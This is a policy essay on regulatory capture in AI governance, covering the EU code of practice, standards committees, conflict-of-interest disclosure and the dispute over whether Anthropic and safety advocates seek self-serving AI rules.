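Unlike a scientific panel, which can only inform a rule, the people who drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI were writing something close to one. The European Commission's AI Office ran the process from September 2024, with about 1,000 participants and 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. The chairs published three drafts before the final text, which came out in July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

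The chairs were academics and policy researchers, chosen by the Commission partly for their independence from developers. Five of the 13, including Bengio, were also writers, advisers or reviewers of the 2026 Safety Report. The overlap has an innocent explanation, since few people know the subject well enough, but it means that a blind spot shared by a handful of experts could appear in both a scientific assessment and a rule.

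In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track technology lobbying in Brussels, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* that developers got separate workshops with the chairs. They said most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings where they could vote for each other's questions.

The Commission answered that anyone could take part and that the independent chairs did the writing. It could also point to the AI Act, which allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up the codes and says that civil society, academics and others "may support the process". A code that developers refused to sign would have been of little use. These are good reasons to hold separate meetings, but not to keep them private. The Commission could have published minutes of each workshop and offered campaigners and academics equal time with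 the chairs.

It is unclear whether the access changed the text. The strongest candidate for such a change is the treatment of large-scale discrimination, which the early drafts listed among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process, complaining that the code did too little to protect reliable information.

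The final text partly reversed the earlier changes. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But the final text is weaker on copyright than the third draft, because it dropped a requirement that developers try to find out whether data they got from others had been collected lawfully.

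By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge over discrimination is plausible but unproven. The AI Act provides a baseline, because its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks. The third draft moved away from that baseline, as many developers wanted. But the chairs may have had another reason, since the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. Records of the developers' workshops could show which reason mattered more.

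The developers didn't get everything they wanted either. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But Meta's refusal doesn't prove that other companies had no undue influence, since a code that is too strict for Meta could still suit OpenAI.

### Technical standards

Companies help write Europe's AI standards. A firm that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act, so the drafters decide much of what the law requires in practice. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

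The imbalance between industry and civil society experts on the committee is serious, but it doesn't show which clauses are worse as a result. Standards committees need engineers who know how products work, and a consultant may have no client with a stake in a given clause. Some of the gap also exists because a company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years and most charities can't. Paying for more civil society experts would be a cheap remedy, as would publishing who proposed each major change, so that outsiders could compare the committee's membership with the text.

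### Do public declarations help?

Tucker and colleagues propose that the UN panel publish its members' interests in full. They point out that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and alongside its reports.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased, however. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess how much money was in several jars of coins, with advice from other volunteers who had a better view. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating was fair once the guessers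 had been warned, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. The guessers did discount it, but not enough to offset the exaggeration.

Disclosure can also create social pressure to follow advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but were sometimes more likely to follow it, because rejecting it felt like accusing the adviser of bias. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private. A diplomat might feel the same pressure when a famous scientist discloses a conflict in person.

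These experiments mostly involved one-off encounters between strangers, whereas a member of a UN panel has a reputation to lose. Another experiment, in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), was more encouraging. Advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. A researcher considering joining a company's advisory board might also decline if the role had to be disclosed.

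The panel's secretariat should publish members' declarations of interest online before work starts, so that members don't have to announce their own conflicts in meetings. But officials shouldn't think publication solves the problem. Someone should also check the declarations, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that many social media researchers left out industry ties that journals required them to disclose.

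### Recusal, balance and pooled money

Drug regulation has produced some of the best evidence on recusal. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At 73% of the meetings, at least one participant declared a conflict, but only about 1% of participants stepped aside. If the others with conflicts had also stepped aside, the votes would often have been less favourable to the drug, but no majority would have changed.

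Pham-Kanter (2014) found a more specific problem in a larger set of votes by the same committees. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, but members who also had ties to its competitors were not. An AI researcher with grants from Google, Microsoft and Meta may therefore be a smaller worry than one who depends on a single company, even if the first has more interests to declare.

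Recusal is harder to apply to a report than to a vote on a drug. A member with a conflict can influence a chapter through dozens of small edits without voting. The panel could ask members not to draft or edit passages about their own employers, funders or investments. They could still answer questions, as on the ozone treaty's technology panel.

Balanced teams can catch biases that no declaration form covers. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles tended to be better when their editors came from both the political left and the right than when they leaned one way. This suggests that opponents can improve a text if they have to agree on the wording, though Wikipedia isn't a scientific panel, and editors who choose to work with their opponents may be unusually patient. The UN balanced its panel by region and sex but hasn't said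 whether it also sought a range of views on how dangerous AI is, which may be the balance that matters most for the report.

Pooled funding would make it harder for one donor to pressure the panel. If 20 donors each gave $250,000 to a common fund, any one of them could withdraw only 5% of the budget. The best example is probably the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which gets its core funding in roughly equal shares from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. After industry attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, the institute commissioned a reanalysis. In 2000 it published the result, which broadly confirmed the study, although its industry funders had reason to dislike that finding. This one success doesn't prove that the model always works.

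### Publishing dissent

Some officials fear that an expert body will lose authority if it admits that its members disagree. There is little direct evidence on this, but in research on uncertainty, Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted a number only slightly less when it came with a range. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. A statement that 31 of 40 members support a finding, with the objection printed underneath, might also reduce trust only slightly.

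If a panel publishes dissents, a government might quote one dissenter and ignore the other 39 members. Requiring dissenters to give reasons and evidence would help, because readers could judge the objection for themselves. A panel could also reserve formal dissents for its main conclusions, so that minor disagreements about wording don't look like scientific disputes.

### Keeping companies out

Campaigners who want AI companies excluded from rule-making often cite the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, to hold those meetings openly, and to keep company employees off national delegations to the treaty's meetings. Regulators may still ask the companies questions, so even these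 rules don't ban contact completely.

It is hard to tell how well the rule works. Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that the treaty sped up the global decline in cigarette smoking. But they tested the whole treaty, and many governments have applied Article 5.3 half-heartedly, so their result is weak evidence about what strict exclusion would achieve.

AI also differs from tobacco in two ways. The 2008 guidelines assume that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with public health, but few people would say that every AI company's interests are irreconcilable with every public interest. Doctors could measure the harm from cigarettes in hospital and death records, without the companies' help. But developers hold much of the equivalent evidence about AI, so a regulator who refused to talk to them would know less about the systems most likely to cause harm.

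Excluding company employees from membership of the panel would deprive it of less information than it might seem, because employees who have signed confidentiality agreements can't tell the other members what their companies keep secret. The panel would probably learn more by sending each developer the same written questions and publishing the answers, along with the names of any developers that refused to reply. It could then hear from employees as witnesses and leave the drafting to people without a stake in the companies. Deciding who has no stake would still be difficult, because so many university researchers have taken industry money or depend on a company for computing power.

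## Whether safety advocates and industry differ in kind

Officials who let companies check a report but not write it assume that a company's stake in the rules distorts its advice more than a safety advocate's does. People in AI policy disagree sharply about this. Some think safety advocates are a different kind of participant because they have nothing to sell. Others see them as one more lobby, or think they unintentionally help the companies.

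### Does profit make the difference?

The case for a difference in kind is that a company can make money from the rules it asks for, and a safety advocate usually can't. If governments banned the training of more powerful models, a campaigner for the ban would be no richer, while developers could lose billions of dollars. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, firmly distinguishes the two groups. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," he said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Wei and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues made a similar distinction when they defined capture as something companies do.

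Adler also co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. A law requiring such benchmarks would presumably create more work for Guidelight. Advocates with nothing at stake are hard to find, and this interest is no reason to doubt Adler's sincerity.

The rival view is that the two sides differ only in degree. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can capture a rule, and Dunlop compares experts to shareholders in the knowledge they create. Safety advocates have jobs, grants and reputations that depend on people taking AI risk seriously, and some of their funders own shares in Anthropic. Belief can also be a stronger motive than money. A company will usually drop a policy once it costs too much, but someone who is trying to prevent human extinction might accept almost any harm to other people.

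Several members of the Trump administration made a cruder version of this argument in September 2026, when they attacked effective altruism. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way to discredit broader anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to legislation. The article also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They could be wrong, but a belief that most of the country shares is hard to dismiss as the private interest of a small movement.

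Everyone in this debate has interests, as people who see only a difference in degree rightly say, but different kinds of interests should bias advice in different places. A safety researcher's salary depends on the risk seeming large and much less on what any particular clause requires, while a developer's profit depends heavily on the clauses. An official should therefore be most careful with the researcher's estimate of the danger and the developer's opinion on where to set a threshold or who should pay for a test.

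### Baptists and bootleggers

The American economist Bruce Yandle offered a third account in 1983, using the example of some southern states that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers quietly rewarded the politicians for doing so, though the two groups didn't have to meet or approve of each other.

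The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free open-source models. He added that some apparent Baptists are paid to be alarmed, and warned that the bootleggers in such coalitions tend to get what they want.

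Andreessen may be right about the bootleggers, but he has a stake too, like a shopkeeper in Yandle's story who wants to open on Sundays. His firm invests in start-ups, and he later helped to fund Leading the Future.

Yandle's account predicts who will support a rule but can't show whether the rule is any good, since a Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness whoever profits from it. The account is most useful for examining a rule's design. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how American environmentalists and eastern coal producers both backed rules that made new power stations remove a share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned clean western coal. A simple limit on sulphur emissions would have let many power stations switch to western coal, often more cheaply, so the design protected the eastern mines even though the environmentalists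 had a good aim.

The AI equivalent would be a clause that is expensive for newcomers and adds little safety. A licence requirement that covered small, harmless models would be suspicious, as would a rule that accepted only the testing methods one developer already used. *Law Proofing the Future* predicts that regulation will drift towards industry's preferences over time, so a law that safety advocates first promoted may later come to suit industry.

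### When safety work takes the place of law

Andreessen fears that talk of AI safety will produce too much regulation, while Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, fear that it will produce too little. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people can use technology to avoid a law or to change it. Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance, because a company that can't read its users' messages escapes some costly duties to hand them over. Safety testing is one of their examples of change.

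In Yew and Judge's account, companies first describe their tests as rigorous enough to detect when a model becomes dangerous. This makes voluntary promises look adequate, such as adding safeguards if a model passes a certain threshold. The companies also describe the science of testing as young, which makes binding law seem premature and more research seem urgent. They fund some of the research, which makes the tests look more rigorous, and the cycle repeats. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light small controlled fires to deprive a large one of fuel.

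Their examples include Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, in which Dario Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had also described the science of risk evaluation to the US government as nascent.

The two claims are in some tension. If a test is too immature to write into law, a company's promise to follow it shouldn't reassure the public much. Developers can reply that a company can replace a bad test in a week, while a legislature may take years. That is a fair reason to keep the details of tests out of statutes, but it doesn't explain why testing itself should be voluntary.

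Yew and Judge say the safety methods may still protect people. They don't show that any legislature held back because of these methods, and California passed a binding safety law in 2025. A better example for their argument is the voluntary safety accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump compared it to a constitution, but the rules were similar to what the companies were already doing, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

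### The charge against Anthropic

Each of the four accounts describes part of Anthropic. It is a very large company founded by people worried about AI safety, it asks for regulation, and it has promoted its own voluntary safety policies.

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay defending what he called appropriate fear of AI. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was still repeating the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

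In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) adds the financial argument that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company can't afford for AI to stop being an effective oligopoly. Writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei then published a long rebuttal. He argued that it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage start-ups because they are among its customers, and he pointed out that the California law it supported exempts smaller developers. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". According to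 Fortune (2025), he acknowledged that his firm had invested in Anthropic, so his praise deserves about as much weight as a rival investor's criticism.

Sacks named a special interest, a method and a result, but he didn't say which clause of which law was worse for the public or what a better clause would have looked like. Anthropic's positions on particular laws are therefore more informative than the argument about its motives.

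| Measure | What Anthropic did | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for lighter enforcement, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs | It wanted a weaker rule |
| Proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | It wanted states to be free to act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | It accepted binding duties, most of which apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
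| Its own draft of a federal bill (October 2026) | Shared it privately with a few congressional offices | It would accept one national law in place of much state law |
| Its proposals for a federal law (November 2026) | Called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models | It wanted stricter rules |

Supporting SB 53 doesn't fit Sacks's charge well, because a company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to back a law that exempts most of them. A start-up might still worry about crossing the $500 million revenue threshold, but a company with that much annual revenue can afford to publish a safety plan.

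The October draft, which became public only because someone leaked it, supports the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants rules that are too weak. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI and its risks, judged that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft expressed ideas the company had advocated for months and left out some things the company would ultimately like to see. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

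About six weeks after the leak, Amodei argued that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The criticism may have changed the company's position, or the draft may have been only an opening offer. The next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence than either essay. If it again overrides stronger state laws and puts little in their place, the charge that the company seeks weak rules will be much more convincing.

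Amodei's latest proposals also fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic wants to keep rivals out. One would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. That would hurt the leading company most, since it has the most useful model to hold back, and would give its rivals time to catch up.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents such steps as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push its competitors to match them. He wrote that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the files someone would need to steal to copy it). No incident had prompted the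 decision.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to give up that much of its lead just to look responsible.

The public may have gained much less than Anthropic gave up. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that research would continue during the delay, and says the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

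The same post is more positive about a less prominent promise. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. According to the group's model, continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The forecasters' praise for the waiting period is more credible because they want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, which gives them a reason to call Anthropic's measures inadequate.

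Both estimates can be right, because Amodei was describing a loss to his company, while the forecasters were describing a benefit to everyone else. The loss is also uncertain. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining a set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

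By Amodei's own account, the delay also looks like less of a sacrifice. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes do too. If so, a well-publicised delay attracts people and business that offset part of the loss. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but not that its motives are uncommercial.

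Outsiders could learn more from the training schedule from before the decision and the records of what the computers did afterwards. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as an employee. They would be well placed to check the schedule and the records and publish their findings.

### Do safety advocates and Anthropic act as one bloc?

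In November 2026 many safety advocates publicly criticized Anthropic, which suggests that they and the company are not a single lobby. The day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it races to build AI that can improve itself, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

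Safety advocates who signed include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of PauseAI. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed. Their co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, but this evidently didn't stop them from signing.

But most of these people share little beyond their distrust of Anthropic. The philosopher Émile Torres, who campaigns against the ideas behind much of the AI safety movement, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who wants AI to develop faster. Tim Estes also signed. He chairs Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that warned Kansas voters about politicians who would regulate AI. Some signatories run AI companies, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor. The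 statement is therefore better evidence of a split between Anthropic and part of the safety movement than of what the company has done.

Not everyone in the movement signed, either. None of the roughly 90 signatories named on the website is from METR or Coefficient Giving. Evaluators and funders may have professional reasons to stay out of such disputes, so their absence doesn't prove that they support the company.

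Resignations are harder to explain as tactics. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before it went public, and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he complained that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how high the stakes were, while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He later joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares. Leaving probably cost him a lot of money, though how much depends on how many shares he could keep.

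Anthropic had also given its former allies a specific reason to leave. In February 2026, it loosened the promise in its responsible scaling policy to stop building more capable models if it couldn't keep them safe. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described that promise as the core of the company's safety effort. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety first.

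The two sides still work together on some things. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Amodei was among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to find ways to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Lifland's group supports three of Amodei's five principles for legislation but wants the pause that Amodei rejects as "infeasible and undesirable". The two sides look like former allies who agree about the danger and several of the remedies but disagree about whether Anthropic should be building the technology.

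### The FTC inquiry and METR

Some news reports on a US investigation made METR, the non-profit that tests models, look like part of the industry. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The headline in Capelouto and Gold (2026) was *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*.

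The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic concerns the risks AI products pose to consumers and whether the companies broke the law the agency enforces. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer and that the agency plans to request information from METR as well as the companies. Nobody has publicly accused METR of a specific offence. METR tests advanced models, so the FTC could want its evidence without suspecting it of anything.

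The inquiry reportedly concerns product safety, so it isn't evidence that METR and the developers have coordinated to capture anything. It is easy to confuse with a separate accusation by the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, that AI companies were trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would protect the leaders from smaller competitors. He could be right both to make that accusation and to investigate, since a company can sell an unsafe product today while exaggerating the dangers of future ones.

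### Three actors compared

The earlier tests are easier to apply to particular organisations than to "industry" or "the safety movement". The table compares Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, with Anthropic and METR.

METR relies on philanthropy and says it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. In 2025 it published a trial in which AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower, an awkward result for an organisation best known for measuring how fast AI is improving.

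| Test | Meta (opposes some regulation) | Anthropic (supports some regulation) | METR (evaluator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the policies it favours? | Meta, through lower compliance costs | Anthropic, if the rules cost its rivals more | METR and similar groups, if the law requires outside testing |
| Has it given advice against its own interest? | **Evidence missing** | Yes, it proposed waiting periods and a government power to block its own models | **Evidence missing** on policy advice, though it has published awkward research |
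| How has it responded to contrary evidence? | **Evidence missing** | Mixed: it called for a slower pace as progress sped up, but loosened its promise to stop | **Evidence missing** on policy advice |
| Is it open about funding? | Largely: it publishes accounts and lobbying costs, but researchers often fail to declare their ties to large platforms | Partly: it is now a listed company, but small shareholders can stay anonymous | Partly: it discloses help from developers, but a **full list of donors and amounts is missing** |
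| What access does it have to officials? | Separate workshops on the EU code, and an employee on the UN panel | The White House accord, and private talks with congressional offices about its draft bill | **Evidence missing**, apart from the FTC's planned request |

The gaps in Meta's column don't prove that it has behaved worse than Anthropic. Anthropic publishes long essays about policy, which give its critics more promises to check than they would have for a company that says little. Officials could ask all three organisations the same written questions, starting with a request for an example of advice they gave that they expected to cost them money.

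METR's column shows why an evaluator isn't automatically neutral. METR would benefit from a law requiring outside testing, which gives it a reason to support testing in general. It also needs developers' cooperation for some of its work, which gives it a reason to go easy on particular developers. Mowshowitz's October post on Anthropic has a section on METR's doubts about the methods behind a risk report, which suggests that METR can still criticise developers.

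### A commercial motive and unaccountable influence

People who argue about whether safety advocates differ from industry often confuse whether someone wants a rule for commercial reasons with whether their influence is accountable. Influence is accountable when outsiders can find out what someone asked for, demand reasons, and get a person acting for the public to overrule them.

Anthropic made two federal proposals, presumably with the same mixture of motives, but its influence was more accountable the second time. It shared its October draft with a few congressional offices, and the public could object only after the draft leaked. It published its November proposals, and within two days Lifland and Mowshowitz had criticised them in detail. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn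 out well if everyone does their job.

Influence can also be unaccountable when nobody is trying to make money. A foundation has no customers or voters to answer to, and the public may never learn what its sponsored fellows worked on. An honest belief that humanity is in danger doesn't make that influence accountable, and may make it less so if the people who hold the belief think the stakes are too high for open debate.

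An official who suspects a commercial motive behind advice can give it less weight. Unaccountable influence requires a different remedy, such as publishing the draft text and the names of the people who proposed each change. Campaigners who want that rule for companies should accept it for foundations and themselves.

### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics of the safety movement worry less about its motives than about the issues it displaces. Officials have limited time, and well-funded advocates may direct it towards disasters that haven't happened. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) argues that governments and corporations dominate the subject, that it has already influenced regulation in undesirable ways, and that it can give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic, starting with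 its first safety policy, paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

Safety advocates can answer that many of the same remedies apply to present harms and catastrophic risks. Outside testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection would help expose both a discriminatory hiring system and a model that could assist a terrorist. When Coxon resigned with a warning about increasingly powerful AI, Public Citizen, a consumer group with no particular commitment to theories of extinction, treated the resignation as further evidence of how Big Tech behaves. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that people don't stop caring about present harms when they read about catastrophe.

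Those experiments didn't test officials, and attention isn't the only limited resource. Critics of the UN panel's first report already think it has the wrong priorities. The EU's code of practice is a more concrete example for them because it makes loss of control a compulsory topic but not discrimination. However, the AI Act's wording may explain that difference better than pressure from people worried about catastrophe.

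A critic who says that attention to catastrophic risks crowded out present harms would have to show what officials would have done otherwise. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI in a year and spends four of them on catastrophic risks. The complaint is strong if the committee spent those four on discrimination the year before, but if it spent them on how to attract data centres, safety advocates have displaced something else. A researcher could compare committees' agendas over several years, along with the budgets of the agencies that enforce discrimination law, since an agency can lose staff even while politicians keep speaking about fairness.
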